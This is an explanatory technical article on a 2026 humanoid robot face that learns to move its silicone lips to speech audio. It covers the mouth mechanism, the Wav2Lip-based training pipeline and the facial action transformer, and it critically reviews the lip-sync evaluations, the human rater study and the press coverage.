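Hu and colleagues stack two motors at each corner, which together can move it across a plane. They do not publish the geometry, but a simple jointed arm shows why two motors are enough. Suppose the first motor turns the upper arm, of length *a*, and the second bends the elbow by an angle θ, moving a forearm of length *b*. The distance *r* from the first motor's shaft to the end of the forearm is then

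*r*² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos θ

If both parts are 20 millimetres long, the end is 40 millimetres away when the elbow is straight and about 28 millimetres away when it is bent at a right angle. The second motor sets this distance, and the first sets the direction. Together they can move the end to any point within a region of the plane limited by the joints and the skin.

Hu and colleagues name two movements: retraction, which draws the corner back, and protrusion, which pushes it outward from the face. They don't say how the plane is tilted. A level plane would suit speech, since a pucker brings the corners forward and towards the middle, but it would suit a smile less, since a smile also lifts them.

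Each side has its own pair of motors, so the software has to keep the two sides matched during ordinary speech. The first Eva avoided this problem by pulling both sides with the same servo.

### Lips that turn outward

The piece that holds the robot's upper lip turns outward as it descends, which rolls the lip forward. Hu and colleagues modelled this motion on how a person's upper lip moves for "w", "r" and "u". Moving the lip straight down would close the mouth but would not make it pout.

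If the linkage always combines the two movements, the robot will pout slightly whenever it lowers its upper lip for an "m". The software could reduce the pout by having the lower lip and jaw do most of the closing. One of the upper lip's other motions might also counteract it.

The lower lip turns outward differently, using a holder on a pivot that has no motor of its own, an arrangement engineers call underactuated. When a motor raises the holder, it tips freely outward on the pivot to follow the soft lip. A holder fixed at one angle would be more likely to crease the silicone or pry at the magnet that attaches it.

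Leaving the pivot unpowered saves a motor in a crowded part of the head, but the software cannot control its angle. The angle depends on how the skin pulls, so a stiffer replacement skin could give the lower lip a slightly different shape for the same commands.

### Why the lips need a push

Eva's wires could pull the corners of the mouth back towards the cheeks because there was skull behind the cheeks to anchor them. A pucker moves the lips away from the skull, and there is nothing in front of the face to anchor a wire to.

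Closing the mouth firmly is difficult for the same reason. To pull the upper lip down against the lower one, a cord would need an anchor near the opening between them. Without that anchor, the lips meet only as firmly as the relaxed skin allows. If the mask hangs slightly open at rest, loosening the cords will not close it.

The linkages of the 2026 head can push the lips together, with a target position slightly past the point of contact so that the soft silicone squashes and fills any small gap. Hu and colleagues say the design produces tightly sealed mouth shapes, but they report no measurements of the force between the lips or any remaining gap.

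Moving the corners of the mouth takes considerable force. In *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots*, Strathearn and Ma describe an earlier robot mouth with movable corners, whose 3D-printed cheek mechanisms cracked under the load. They tried several other printable materials, which also failed, and then cut the part from aluminium. They considered movable corners necessary because a mouth that cannot purse or stretch its corners cannot form accurate lip positions.

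### Making a /b/, an /f/ and a /w/

Hu and colleagues photographed the finished shapes but did not list the motor positions for each one. The movements below follow from the mechanism and from how people make the same sounds.

**/b/ as in "bat".** The robot raises its jaw and lower lip and lowers its upper lip until the lips meet. People also use all three parts to close their lips. The corners of the mouth can stay still, since the Ohio State guide treats mouth width as unimportant for this shape.

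The jaw does not have to close completely. *Articulatory Performance in Dysarthria* mentions experiments in which a block held people's jaws still and they compensated with the lower lip. The robot could do something similar in "papa" by leaving its jaw partly open and closing the gap with its lips, which would avoid two long jaw movements.

A person makes a /b/ by building up air behind the lips and releasing it. The robot has no breath, so its motors have to part the lips just as the loudspeaker plays the burst of sound. If the motors are late, the viewer hears the /b/ while the lips are still closed.

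**/f/ as in "far".** The jaw rises most of the way and the lower lip lifts to the edge of the upper teeth. The upper lip stays high enough to leave the teeth visible. This shape requires the lips to move separately. Papadopoulos and Harte describe it as one of the most visually distinct visemes because the contact between lip and teeth is visible and stable.

The lower lip's passive pivot may be a disadvantage for an /f/. Animators draw the lower lip tucked in for this sound, but the pivot tips it outward as it rises. The lower lip's second motion might pull it back, or the teeth might hold it in place. The photographs show the resulting lip shape, but the description doesn't make clear how the robot produces it.

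To form the /w/ in "well", both corners of the mouth move forward and towards the middle, which narrows the mouth. The upper lip moves down and the lower lip moves up, both turning outward, while the jaw stays nearly closed. The lips must stop before they touch, leaving a small round opening. For the "e" that follows, the corners draw back and the jaw drops.

Human lips protrude in a similar way. According to *Anatomical features of the incisivus labii superioris muscle*, small muscles above and below the mouth draw its corners inward, and the ring of muscle around it lowers the upper lip. Together, these muscles push the lips forward.

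Of the three shapes, /w/ uses the most of the new mechanism. All four corner motions have to be coordinated with each other and with both lips, and an error in any of them changes the size or shape of the opening. This may help explain why Lipson named "W", along with "B", among the sounds that still gave trouble.

### No tongue

Hu and colleagues describe lips, a jaw and teeth, but no tongue. A tongue would not affect the sound of the robot's speech. Strathearn and Ma make the same point about robots in general, but they gave their own robot a silicone tongue that a wire raises and lowers, because they thought a mouth without one looked less natural.

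In people, the tongue forms most of the consonants that the lips do not. According to a chart from the Colorado Department of Education, the tongue goes between the teeth for the two "th" sounds, against the ridge behind the upper teeth for sounds such as /t/ and /d/, and against the soft palate for /k/ and /g/.

The "th" sounds look the most wrong, because a viewer can normally see the tip of the tongue. In "the" or "think", this robot can show parted teeth with nothing between them. An /l/ may also look wrong if the mouth is open wide enough to show that no tongue rises behind the teeth. Vowels are affected too, since a person's tongue shifts position for each one, but the difference is harder to see.

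The loss is small for /k/ and /g/, because the tongue forms these sounds at the back of the mouth. Papadopoulos and Harte studied a speech-recognition program that uses both video and sound, and tested how well each viseme could be identified from the program's internal data. The group containing /k/ and /g/ was hard to identify from video alone, even with real human faces. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 69 percent with video alone to 93 percent when the program also had clear sound. A person listening to the robot in a quiet room may likewise get from the voice most of what the tongue would have shown, although a program is only a rough guide to what people notice.

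The target of 24 consonants therefore refers to lip shapes, and for many of those sounds the lips are the less important part. Hu and colleagues seem to overlook this when they explain why they chose the test words "mat", "hat", "at" and "cat". They write that a plosive (a consonant made by blocking the air and then releasing it), such as /t/, requires the lips to close briefly. That is true of /p/ and /b/, but the tongue makes the closure for /t/. A robot that closed its lips at the end of "cat" would appear to be saying "cap". The mistake need not affect the robot's movements, because its software takes them from generated video.

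### Microphone, loudspeaker and computer

The head's microphone picks up the other person's speech. The robot doesn't need the microphone to move its own lips, because the software already has the audio it is about to play through the loudspeaker.

Small computers in the robot's base control the motors. Hu and colleagues call them edge computing devices, meaning they process data locally instead of on a distant server. Lip commands therefore don't have to cross the internet, where a delay of even a fraction of a second could make the mouth close too late for a "b". Putting the computers in the base also leaves more room in the head for motors and linkages.

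Hu and colleagues mention only motor control when they describe these computers. In the full system they describe, the words can come from ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A slow connection could then delay the robot's answer, but it should not put the lips out of sync with the voice once the audio is ready.

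## How the face learned to move its lips to speech

The ten-motion mouth needs a new set of motor commands for every moment of speech. Builders of earlier talking robots usually sorted speech sounds into categories and designed a lip movement for each category, with its own path and duration. Hu and colleagues object that this method is laborious, requires the software to know the words before it can time the movements, and does not improve as the robot gathers more data.

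The 2026 method uses sound to generate a video of the robot's own face saying the words, then finds motor commands that reproduce the video. It doesn't use a table of sounds. Eva 2.0 also worked from a generated picture of itself, but that picture was based on a person's facial landmarks instead of sound.

### Babbling in front of a camera

At first the robot had no commands suited to speech, so it babbled while a camera recorded its face. Its movements included opening and closing the mouth, pushing the lips out, drawing them back, and combinations of these. The software stored each frame, Xₜ, with the motor command at that moment, Aₜ.

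Hu and colleagues describe a front-facing camera in their main text, but in a figure caption they mention a side-view camera that captured the lips in three dimensions. The angle matters for a pucker because lips moving straight towards a camera change little in the picture.

The training set contains 20,000 real frames. In one test the team shifted the video by 0.033 seconds to imitate frame drift, which suggests a rate of 30 frames a second. At that rate, the training set lasts about 11 minutes.

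### A video of the robot speaking

A text-to-speech program turned the chosen words into audio. The team then gave this audio and their babbling videos to Wav2Lip, existing software that alters a video of a face so that its lips match an audio track. The software produced a video in which the robot seems to speak.

Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020) describe Wav2Lip in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*. For each frame, the network receives the original face for its appearance, a copy with the lower half blanked out for its position, and the matching audio. It then fills in the lower half with a mouth that suits the sound.

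Earlier programs of this kind often produced the wrong lip shapes. Prajwal and colleagues found that one reason was the programs' training. The lips account for less than 4 percent of the picture, so a network could reduce most of its error by getting the cheeks and background right. The researchers therefore added a second network, a "lip-sync expert", which takes five frames and a piece of audio and estimates the probability, P, that they belong together.

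The penalty for bad timing is −log P. If the expert puts the probability of a match at 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11, and at 0.1 it rises to 2.3. The full training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L = 0.90 × L_recon + 0.03 × E_sync + 0.07 × L_gen

where L_recon is the average pixel error, E_sync is the expert's penalty and L_gen is a penalty for pictures that look artificial.

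Prajwal and colleagues trained the expert on real videos and then left it unchanged. When they instead kept training it on generated faces, its accuracy at detecting mismatched sound fell from 91.6 to 73.6 percent. They think it had started responding to flaws in the images instead of errors in timing.

A robot with a silicone face and a synthetic voice is an unusual use for Wav2Lip. Prajwal and colleagues report that the software works on computer-generated faces and synthetic voices, so using it with a silicone face is a reasonable extrapolation. However, their 14 evaluators rated the lip synchronisation of their preferred version lower with synthetic voices (3.85 out of 5) than with recorded speech from other videos (4.18). The synthetic clips were also translations into other languages, so the voice may not be the only cause.

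Wav2Lip has no information about motors or silicone, so it may draw a mouth shape that the robot cannot make. It also outputs pictures rather than motor commands. The rest of the method turns these pictures into movements that the hardware can perform.

### Sixteen numbers for each face

A generated frame and a real one may differ in sharpness or shading even when the mouths have the same shape. Hu and colleagues therefore compare compressed versions of the frames, made with a variational autoencoder (VAE). This network has an encoder, which reduces a picture to 16 numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. With only 16 numbers, the encoder has to keep whatever varies most between pictures, which should mostly be the lips and jaw when the head moves only its mouth.

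For each of the 16 numbers, the encoder returns a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², and the software draws a value at random from that range. Training reduces the squared pixel error of the rebuilt picture plus a second penalty, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its standard form is

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. It keeps the latent vectors packed around zero without large gaps, so a small change in the vector should produce a small change in the face. The next step depends on this, because it treats two mouths as similar if their vectors are close.

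The team first trained the VAE on the 20,000 real frames alone, then on a mixture of those and 5,173 generated frames (a little under three minutes of video at 30 frames a second). In the second stage, they tried to keep the new latent vectors close to those of the original network. Otherwise, the VAE might have put all the generated frames in one region of the latent space and all the real ones in another. A generated picture of closed lips could then have been nearer to a generated open mouth than to a real closed one.

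Compression may also explain some of the trouble with "b" that Lipson acknowledged. The VAE learns from pixel error over the whole picture, a kind of loss that Prajwal and colleagues found to be a poor measure of lip accuracy. A thin dark gap between the lips changes very few pixels, but it distinguishes a slightly open mouth from the closed mouth that "b" requires. How much this matters depends on how closely the team cropped the pictures around the mouth.

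### Matching each frame to a real one

The software now has a latent vector L′ₜ for each generated frame and a vector Lᵢ for each real one. It measures the straight-line distance between them,

d = ‖L′ₜ − Lᵢ‖

and picks the real frame with the smallest distance. The command that produced that frame becomes the command for that moment of speech.

In an invented example with two numbers per vector instead of 16, the generated frame has the vector (0.5, −1.0), and two real frames have (0.4, −0.8) and (0.9, −1.1). Their distances from the generated frame are √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22 and √(0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.41, so the software takes the command from the first real frame, which is closer. The robot has already made that face, so its motors can make it again.

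The closest face may still be a poor match. Random movement of ten parts rarely produces a clean "w", with both corners forward and the lips almost touching. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the process. Their account is short, but it appears that the software added random noise to the matched commands, the robot performed these variations on camera, and the software searched the new recordings for closer matches.

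The noise is essential because without it the robot would replay the matched commands and record the same faces again. Small variations give it a chance of finding a slightly better pucker, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

The team considered the results satisfactory after four rounds. They did not publish the error after each round, so it is hard to tell whether the fourth still helped or a fifth would have. They describe the 20,000 real samples as following typical speech patterns, which suggests that the final training set came largely from the refined rounds rather than the original babbling.

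This uses the robot's time better than Eva 2.0's purely random data collection, because later rounds concentrate on faces that speech requires. But the training set probably contains few other faces, so a robot that had to talk while smiling might need further rounds with smiling examples.

### The facial action transformer

Matching alone could drive the robot, but it handles each frame separately. The robot can close its lips with the jaw high, or with the jaw lower and the lower lip lifted further. If one frame matches a recording with a high jaw and the next matches one with a low jaw, the two still pictures look alike, but the jaw has to jump in a thirtieth of a second, and viewers would see a twitch.

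The facial action transformer (FAT) replaces matching when the robot speaks. A transformer is a neural network that relates the items in a sequence to one another. This one receives the two previous motor commands and the latent vectors of the current and next frames, and it returns commands for those two frames:

(Aₜ₋₂, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ, Lₜ₊₁) → (Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁)

If each command has ten values, one for each motion of the mouth, the FAT takes in 52 numbers and returns 20.

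The network can work out where the motors are from the previous commands. If the jaw was low in the last two frames, the FAT can close the mouth with the lower lip and avoid the jump. The next frame's latent vector shows where the mouth is going, so the motors can start moving there. The outputs are continuous values, unlike Eva 2.0's five positions per motor, so a lip can move smoothly instead of in steps.

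The team trained the FAT only on the robot's own recordings. Each example pairs latent vectors from real frames with the commands that produced those frames. The team doubled the set to 40,000 frames by adding a reversed copy of the recordings, so a clip of a mouth closing also serves as an example of a mouth opening.

Reversing a recording does not quite reproduce how a soft face moves. Silicone lags slightly behind the motors, so the skin moves after the command in a real recording but before it in the reversed copy. The error is small if the lag is much shorter than a frame, but half of the training examples contain it.

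Relying on previous commands is also risky. Motors move only a little between frames, so a network can score quite well by repeating the last command with a minor adjustment. On a real face, the lips would then move late. The previous commands are recorded ones during training but the FAT's own outputs during speech, so a mistake in one frame can affect the next. The FAT receives no pictures of the robot's actual face as it speaks, so it cannot detect and correct lips that have failed to meet.

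### An extra penalty for open lips

The main training loss for the FAT is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between the predicted command Âₜ and the recorded command Aₜ:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |Aₜ − Âₜ|

where N is the number of frames in the sequence. This treats every error alike. A corner of the mouth that sits slightly too far back costs as much as a lower lip that stops just short of the upper one, although viewers are much more likely to notice the lip.

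Hu and colleagues therefore added a closure loss for the upper lip (*u*), the lower lip (*l*) and the jaw (*j*). For one frame it is

closure = k₀ × max(0, Â_u − A_u) + k₁ × max(0, A_l − Â_l) + k₂ × max(0, A_j − Â_j)

The constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ set the weight of each part. Each term counts errors in one direction only. The signs imply that a larger value means a higher position, so the loss grows when the upper lip is too high or when the lower lip or jaw is too low. Errors that press the lips together more firmly add nothing. The total is

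total = MAE + λ × closure

where λ sets the importance of closure. The paper does not give values for λ or the three constants.

The table is a worked example for one frame of a "b", with invented commands on a scale from 0 to 1. It assumes that the other seven commands are exactly right, the MAE averages over all ten, each k is 1 and λ is 0.5.

| | Recorded command | Prediction with lips too far apart | Prediction with lips pressed together |
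|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Lower lip | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Jaw | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MAE | | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Closure loss | | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Total loss | | 0.068 | 0.023 |

For the prediction with the lips too far apart, the absolute errors are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. They add up to 0.13, and dividing by ten gives an MAE of 0.013. The upper lip is 0.06 too high and the lower lip 0.05 too low, so the closure loss is 0.11. The jaw is higher than it needs to be, which adds nothing to the closure loss. The total loss is 0.013 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.068.

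Pressing the lips together gives the same MAE but only a third of the total loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards firm closure when its prediction is uncertain. This suits soft silicone lips, which still look closed when they press slightly too hard.

Hu and colleagues describe the closure loss as a remedy for "b", "p" and "m", but their formula sums it over every frame, so it would also penalise a mouth that opens slightly too wide for an "ah". If they applied it as written, the robot's mouth should be a little more closed overall when it speaks.

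A more serious limit of the loss is that it compares commands with other commands, and the correct ones come from the robot's own recordings. If Wav2Lip draws a "b" with the lips slightly parted, or the VAE blurs the gap, the FAT will produce slightly parted lips, and its training will not have counted that as an error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they need a loss function that better captures what matters to viewers.

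### From the word "papa" to the motors

Hu and colleagues single out "papa" and "mama" as especially demanding because the lips have to close and open twice in a short time. This example follows their steps but uses invented frame counts.

The text-to-speech program turns "papa" into half a second of audio. Wav2Lip produces 15 frames of the robot's face, with the lips closed in frames 1 to 3, open in 4 to 8, closed in 9 to 11 and open in 12 to 15. The VAE's encoder turns these into 15 latent vectors of 16 numbers each.

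The second "p" shows what the FAT adds. Suppose the software runs it at every frame. At frame 8 the mouth is still open, but the FAT already has the latent vector for frame 9, in which the lips are closed. It also has the commands for frames 6 and 7, which show how far the jaw has dropped, so it can start raising the lower lip before frame 9. The motors carry out the commands while the loudspeaker plays the audio.

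One frame of warning is only about 33 milliseconds, while Hu and colleagues note that people typically start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound. The generated video may already include some of this early movement, because Wav2Lip learned from people who speak that way, but the motors and skin add a delay. To reduce this delay, the team suggests adding a component trained on closely aligned sound, video and motor data.

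According to Prajwal and colleagues, viewers can notice a mismatch between lips and sound that lasts 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. The second closure in this example lasts 0.1 seconds, so lips that were three frames late would miss it entirely.

The software turns audio into pictures and pictures into commands, and none of these steps identifies the sound as a "p". The software also doesn't use the 12 mouth shapes that guided the design of the hardware. The robot can therefore also perform audio that did not start as text. The team used the same software to move the lips to a song made with Suno, an AI music generator.

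### Was there a mirror?

Columbia Engineering describes the training more simply in its announcement. The researchers put the robot in front of a mirror, where it made thousands of random faces "like a child", then had it watch YouTube videos of people talking and singing. Lipson gave The Debrief much the same account, saying that the AI learns by watching humans, then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing the two.

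The mirror is most likely a figure of speech for an outside camera. Hu and colleagues mention only a camera that recorded the robot from the front or side, and the team had used an outside camera for EMO in 2024. A real mirror would be possible, since the head has cameras in its eyes, and the description of the public dataset says that the robot captured the images.

The difference matters little for the learning method, since either arrangement pairs a command with a picture of the face. It matters more for what readers imagine. The robot's software does not have to work out that the moving face is its own, as a child at a mirror does, because the researchers already know that the pictures they supply show the robot.

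### Is it a "vision-to-action language model"?

Columbia Engineering calls this way of learning to move the motors a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA. New Atlas repeated the label.

In robotics, VLA normally stands for vision-language-action. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) define a VLA model as one that requires both images and instructions in ordinary language and directly generates control commands. An example would be a model that receives a camera picture and the words "put the cup on the shelf", then moves a robot arm's joints accordingly.

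The FAT in the lip software receives compressed images and returns motor commands, so "vision-to-action" is a fair description, but it receives no instructions. Text enters only at the text-to-speech stage, as words for the robot to pronounce. ChatGPT can write those words, but it does not choose the lip movements, and the FAT works the same way whatever the words mean.

The models also differ in scale. The FAT learned one task from 20,000 frames and their reversed copies. RT-1, one of the models that Kawaharazuka and colleagues review, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. OpenVLA, another model in their review, is built on a language model with seven billion parameters.

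The FAT resembles some recent VLA models in one way, though it isn't a language model. Those models produce several successive actions at once to keep the movement smooth, and the FAT does this on a small scale by returning two commands together.

### YouTube, or the BBC?

The claim about YouTube is harder to reconcile with the paper, in which Hu and colleagues describe no training on videos of people. They trained the VAE on real and generated pictures of the robot, and the FAT on the robot's own recordings. Their public dataset contains robot images, motor commands and generated videos of the robot, and its description lists no human video among the training files.

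The method still depends on knowledge of how human lips move, but it gets that knowledge from Wav2Lip, which had learned it years earlier. Prajwal and colleagues trained Wav2Lip only on the training portion of a dataset called LRS2, about 29 hours of video. *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* describes LRS2 as clips from BBC television, and *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* names *Countryfile* and *Top Gear* among the dataset's sources.

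In the Wav2Lip paper, Prajwal and colleagues used YouTube videos only to test their finished network, not to train it. They downloaded some videos to see how well it handled difficult footage, and they also tested it on LRS3, a set of TED talks from YouTube.

The hours of example speech apparently came from British television, and it was Wav2Lip that learned from them. If Hu and colleagues retrained Wav2Lip on YouTube videos, this would be wrong, but they do not mention doing so. The announcement's reference to people singing is also doubtful, because Wav2Lip's training data came from a collection made for lip-reading research. The robot's singing probably relies on what the network learned from speech.

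The story may have come from Columbia Engineering's 2024 announcement of EMO's smile. EMO did learn to predict smiles from videos of people, but in 2026 the team used existing software for the corresponding task.

The Independent reversed the two stages of the announcement, writing that the robot learned to use its 26 motors by watching YouTube and practised human lip movements in the mirror. In the announcement, the robot used the mirror to learn what its own motors do, which videos of people could not teach it, and then learned human lip movements from YouTube.

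The Creative Machines Lab claims more broadly on its website that the robot learned to use its face "directly by observing humans", though "indirectly" would be more accurate. The 2026 paper's abstract similarly describes the robot as inferring lip movements directly from speech audio, but the system first generates a video from the audio.

The networks in the published method do not learn from the robot's conversations, although Lipson promised in the announcement that "the more it interacts with humans, the better it will get." More babbling could teach the FAT to reproduce a target mouth more exactly. If the target is wrong, the team would need a better version of Wav2Lip or would have to add the training on human video that the announcement describes.

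## What the lip-sync tests showed

Hu and colleagues measured how closely the real robot's face followed a generated video of the same robot. They used this standard because a recording of a person shows the movements on a different face, which makes it hard to tell what the robot's lips should do at each moment. They also asked people to choose between videos of the robot moving its lips in different ways.

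### Distance from a synthetic target

The main score compares each frame of the real robot with the matching frame of the generated video. The software encodes both with the VAE and calculates the mean squared error (MSE) between their 16-number latent vectors:

MSE = (1/16) Σ (Lᵢ − L′ᵢ)²

Here Lᵢ is a number from the real frame and L′ᵢ is the corresponding number from the generated one. The score for a passage of speech is the average over all its frames. A lower score is better, and 0 would mean that the encoder's numbers for the real and generated frames matched throughout.

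This score has the advantage of covering the whole picture. Landmark software may draw the same outline around an open mouth whether or not the teeth show, even though seeing the teeth helps viewers tell an /f/ from an "ah".

The calculation doesn't use the sound. A robot that exactly copied a wrong mouth shape would get a perfect score of 0. If Wav2Lip drew a "b" with slightly parted lips, a robot that closed its lips properly would score worse than one that left them open.

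The score also favours the team's own method, because the FAT's task is to find commands that reproduce the target's latent vectors. The simpler methods in the comparison work from landmarks or loudness, so they weren't designed to minimise this distance.

### Scores on three passages

ChatGPT wrote the three test passages, in which the robot talks about its programming, its lack of consciousness and its value compared with a human's. Together they total 1,473 frames, or about 49 seconds at 30 frames a second.

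The team compared their method with three simpler ones. For each generated frame, landmark matching finds the recorded robot face with the closest landmarks. The loudness method moves only the jaw, opening it further as the voice gets louder. The random method plays commands from the robot's recorded data regardless of the sound. The team also ran two tests of their own method with its timing shifted.

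| Method | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Full method, shifted by 0.033 s | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Full method, shifted by 0.5 s | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Landmark matching | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random commands | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Jaw driven by loudness | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

The full method's error is about 40 times smaller than that of random commands. Because the score squares each difference, the typical distance between the faces is six or seven times smaller. The method is also consistent, with an error of 0.054 on its worst frame, far below the average error of each of the three simpler methods.

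Those methods are easy to beat, though. A motionless face would have been a useful comparison, and the half-second shift gives a rough estimate of its score. If mouth positions half a second apart are unrelated, the average squared difference between them is twice their average squared difference from a fixed middle position. A face frozen in that position would then score about 0.15 to 0.18, better than all three.

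The team also left out two stronger baselines. They could have picked the recorded face with the closest latent vector for each frame, as they did when making their training data, which would have shown how much the FAT adds. They could also have tested a hand-designed set of mouth shapes, the approach they criticise in their introduction.

The loudness method did worse than random commands on every passage. Hu and colleagues explain that the random commands still come from speech-like recordings, while the loudness method controls only the jaw. A jaw that moves in time with the voice therefore scores worse on this measure than speech-like lip shapes at the wrong moments.

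### A shift of one frame

The results table lists the shorter shift as 0.033 seconds, or one frame, but it appears twice in the discussion as 0.33 seconds. The table must be right, because a shift of a third of a second should score nearly as badly as a half-second shift, and this one scored only about 0.05.

The slip matters because Hu and colleagues write that even a 0.33-second shift "introduces noticeable errors", but the shift they tested was one frame, or 33 milliseconds. It made the score 3.5 to 4.8 times worse, but viewers probably would not notice it. *Perceptually Accurate 3D Talking Head Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people notice a mismatch when speech comes more than 50 milliseconds before the lip movement or more than 220 milliseconds after it.

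The scores also imply that the recordings and the target line up to within a fraction of a frame, since a lag of one frame would have raised the error to about 0.05. Either the motors and skin keep up that well, or the team aligned the videos before scoring them. Alignment would have removed any constant delay between the voice and the lips from the scores. Hu and colleagues write that they hope to reduce "residual asynchrony", so some delay probably remains.

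### The same comparison on another robot

In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own robot face. They retrained the Columbia method on 129,431 pairs of images and motor positions, then tested it on two spoken clips and one sung clip from a single actor, about 12 seconds in all.

The methods ranked in the same order on Fu and colleagues' robot. The Columbia method scored 0.017 to 0.020, landmark matching 0.40 to 0.45, random commands about 0.60 to 0.62, and the loudness method 0.69 to 0.90. The figures from the two robots are not directly comparable, because latent distances depend on the network that produced the vectors. But Fu and colleagues had no reason to favor Columbia's method, since they were presenting a rival that scored slightly better. Their result makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on a peculiarity of one robot.

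### What 1,300 raters chose

For the human study, Hu and colleagues recruited 1,300 people through Amazon's crowd-work services. They cut the three passages into 13 clips of two to seven seconds and repeated each clip five times in a row. They filmed the robot from about 30 degrees to one side so that forward lip movements would be visible.

Each rater judged one clip. A synthetic reference video of the robot appeared at the top of the screen, with three videos of the physical robot below it, one each for the full method, the loudness method and landmark matching. The rater could replay the videos before picking one of the three.

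Raters chose the full method 812 times (62.46 percent), the loudness method 301 times (23.15 percent) and landmark matching 187 times (14.38 percent). Random guessing would give each about a third. The full method also came first on all 13 clips, with between 54 and 72 percent of the votes, so the result does not depend on a few favorable clips.

It is less clear what the raters were judging. According to the study's description, they chose the video that most closely matched the reference in lip motion and timing, which they could do with the sound off. The survey screenshot instead shows a question about which version's lips are most accurate with the audio.

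The reference video may have favored the full method under either wording, since that method works by copying a generated video. Raters were at least not comparing the robot with the exact video it had copied, because the team made the reference with a program called Heygem and the robot's target with Wav2Lip. Hu and colleagues included a reference because raters without one had judged a robotic face inconsistently. They suggest studies without a reference as a next step.

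The raters also had to pick one of three versions, so the study shows which they preferred but not whether they thought any of them looked good. The team acknowledges this and says it aimed to check for progress over simpler methods. Fu and colleagues' raters scored each version separately, from 1 to 5. They gave the retrained Columbia method 3.40 for lip synchronisation and 2.98 for realism, well ahead of the simpler methods but far from the top of the scale. Fu and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

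Hu and colleagues incorrectly write that no past research on robot lip motion had reported human studies. In *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation* (2012), Ishi, Liu and colleagues had people rate how natural the lips of a Geminoid android looked. They also tested an animated face, which scored higher than the robot. In their later study, *Lip Motion Generation Method Based on Formants for Tele-presence Humanoid Robots* (2013), raters thought lip motion calculated from the voice looked more natural than motion copied from video or motion capture of a speaker.

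### Why the two rankings disagree

Raters preferred the loudness method to landmark matching, although its automatic score was much worse. It got more votes on 12 of the 13 clips and tied on the other.

One likely reason is smoothness. Landmark matching picks each frame separately, so the mouth can twitch, and the automatic score doesn't penalize this. A jaw that follows the loudness of the voice makes few shapes, but it moves steadily and opens at the right moments.

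People may also care more about the size of a movement than about its exact timing. Lee and colleagues showed people two digital talking heads. One had accurate timing, but its lips did not move more for louder speech. The other's lip movements matched the loudness but were 100 milliseconds out of sync, and 82.6 percent preferred it. The test used digital heads rather than robots, but the result could explain why a crude jaw movement did better with viewers than expected from its score.

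Fu and colleagues' raters rated landmark matching slightly above the loudness method for lip synchronisation (2.05 against 1.69), so Columbia's reversal may not hold for every robot. But they rated random commands worst, whereas the loudness method did worst on latent distance, the automatic score. In both studies, then, latent distance underrates the loudness method, which moves the jaw with the voice.

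Other automatic scores also agree poorly with human judgment. *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025), a paper on dubbing videos, reports a correlation of only 0.36 between LSE-D, a standard lip-sync measure, and the ratings of five people. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) describes LSE-D's agreement with human judgment as very limited. The human study is therefore better evidence for the Columbia method than the 40-fold difference in MSE.

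### Men, women and careless clicks

Men chose the full method much more often than women did, 72 percent (426 of 595) to 55 percent (384 of 703). The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Hu and colleagues publish the counts but do not discuss the difference.

Men probably didn't just happen to see easier clips. The full method's share ranged only from 54 to 72 percent across the clips, so to explain the gap between men and women, nearly all the men would have had to see the clips where it did best and nearly all the women the clips where it did worst.

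The gap between men and women may reflect more guessing among women, which fits the numbers better than a different taste in lip movements. If 56 percent of women had chosen as the men did and the other 44 percent had picked at random, women would have given the three methods 55, 26 and 20 percent of their votes. The actual shares were 55, 26 and 19 percent. The guesses could have come from people who saw no clear difference or from people who clicked through the task for the payment. Hu and colleagues do not report an attention check, such as a trial with an obvious answer, that could distinguish the two. If many raters did guess, the preference among attentive raters was stronger than 62 percent.

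The team describes the raters as balanced by age and gender, but only 21 of the 1,300 were over 45. That is a serious gap because the team proposes the technology for elder care.

### Did closed lips make the difference?

Hu and colleagues also conclude that their method helps most with speech that requires closed or rounded lips. They report that it received 67.6 percent of the votes on five clips with many of these movements, compared with 57.4 percent on five clips with more fricatives (hissing sounds such as /f/ and /s/) and open vowels.

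The grouping does not support this. The first group consists of the five clips on which the method did best, and the second consists of the five on which it did worst. The phonetic labels don't separate the groups either. Clips 4 and 5 have the same labels (sounds made with closed lips, sounds made with the lip against the teeth, and rounded vowels) but are in different groups. The team may or may not have sorted the clips by result, but a fair test would assign them to groups before counting the votes.

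### Eleven languages

The team also played the robot speech in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. Each language had one test sentence, except English, which had two recordings, one in a female voice and one in an older male voice. The average errors for the other ten languages all fell within the error bars of the female English recording. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the system generalises well.

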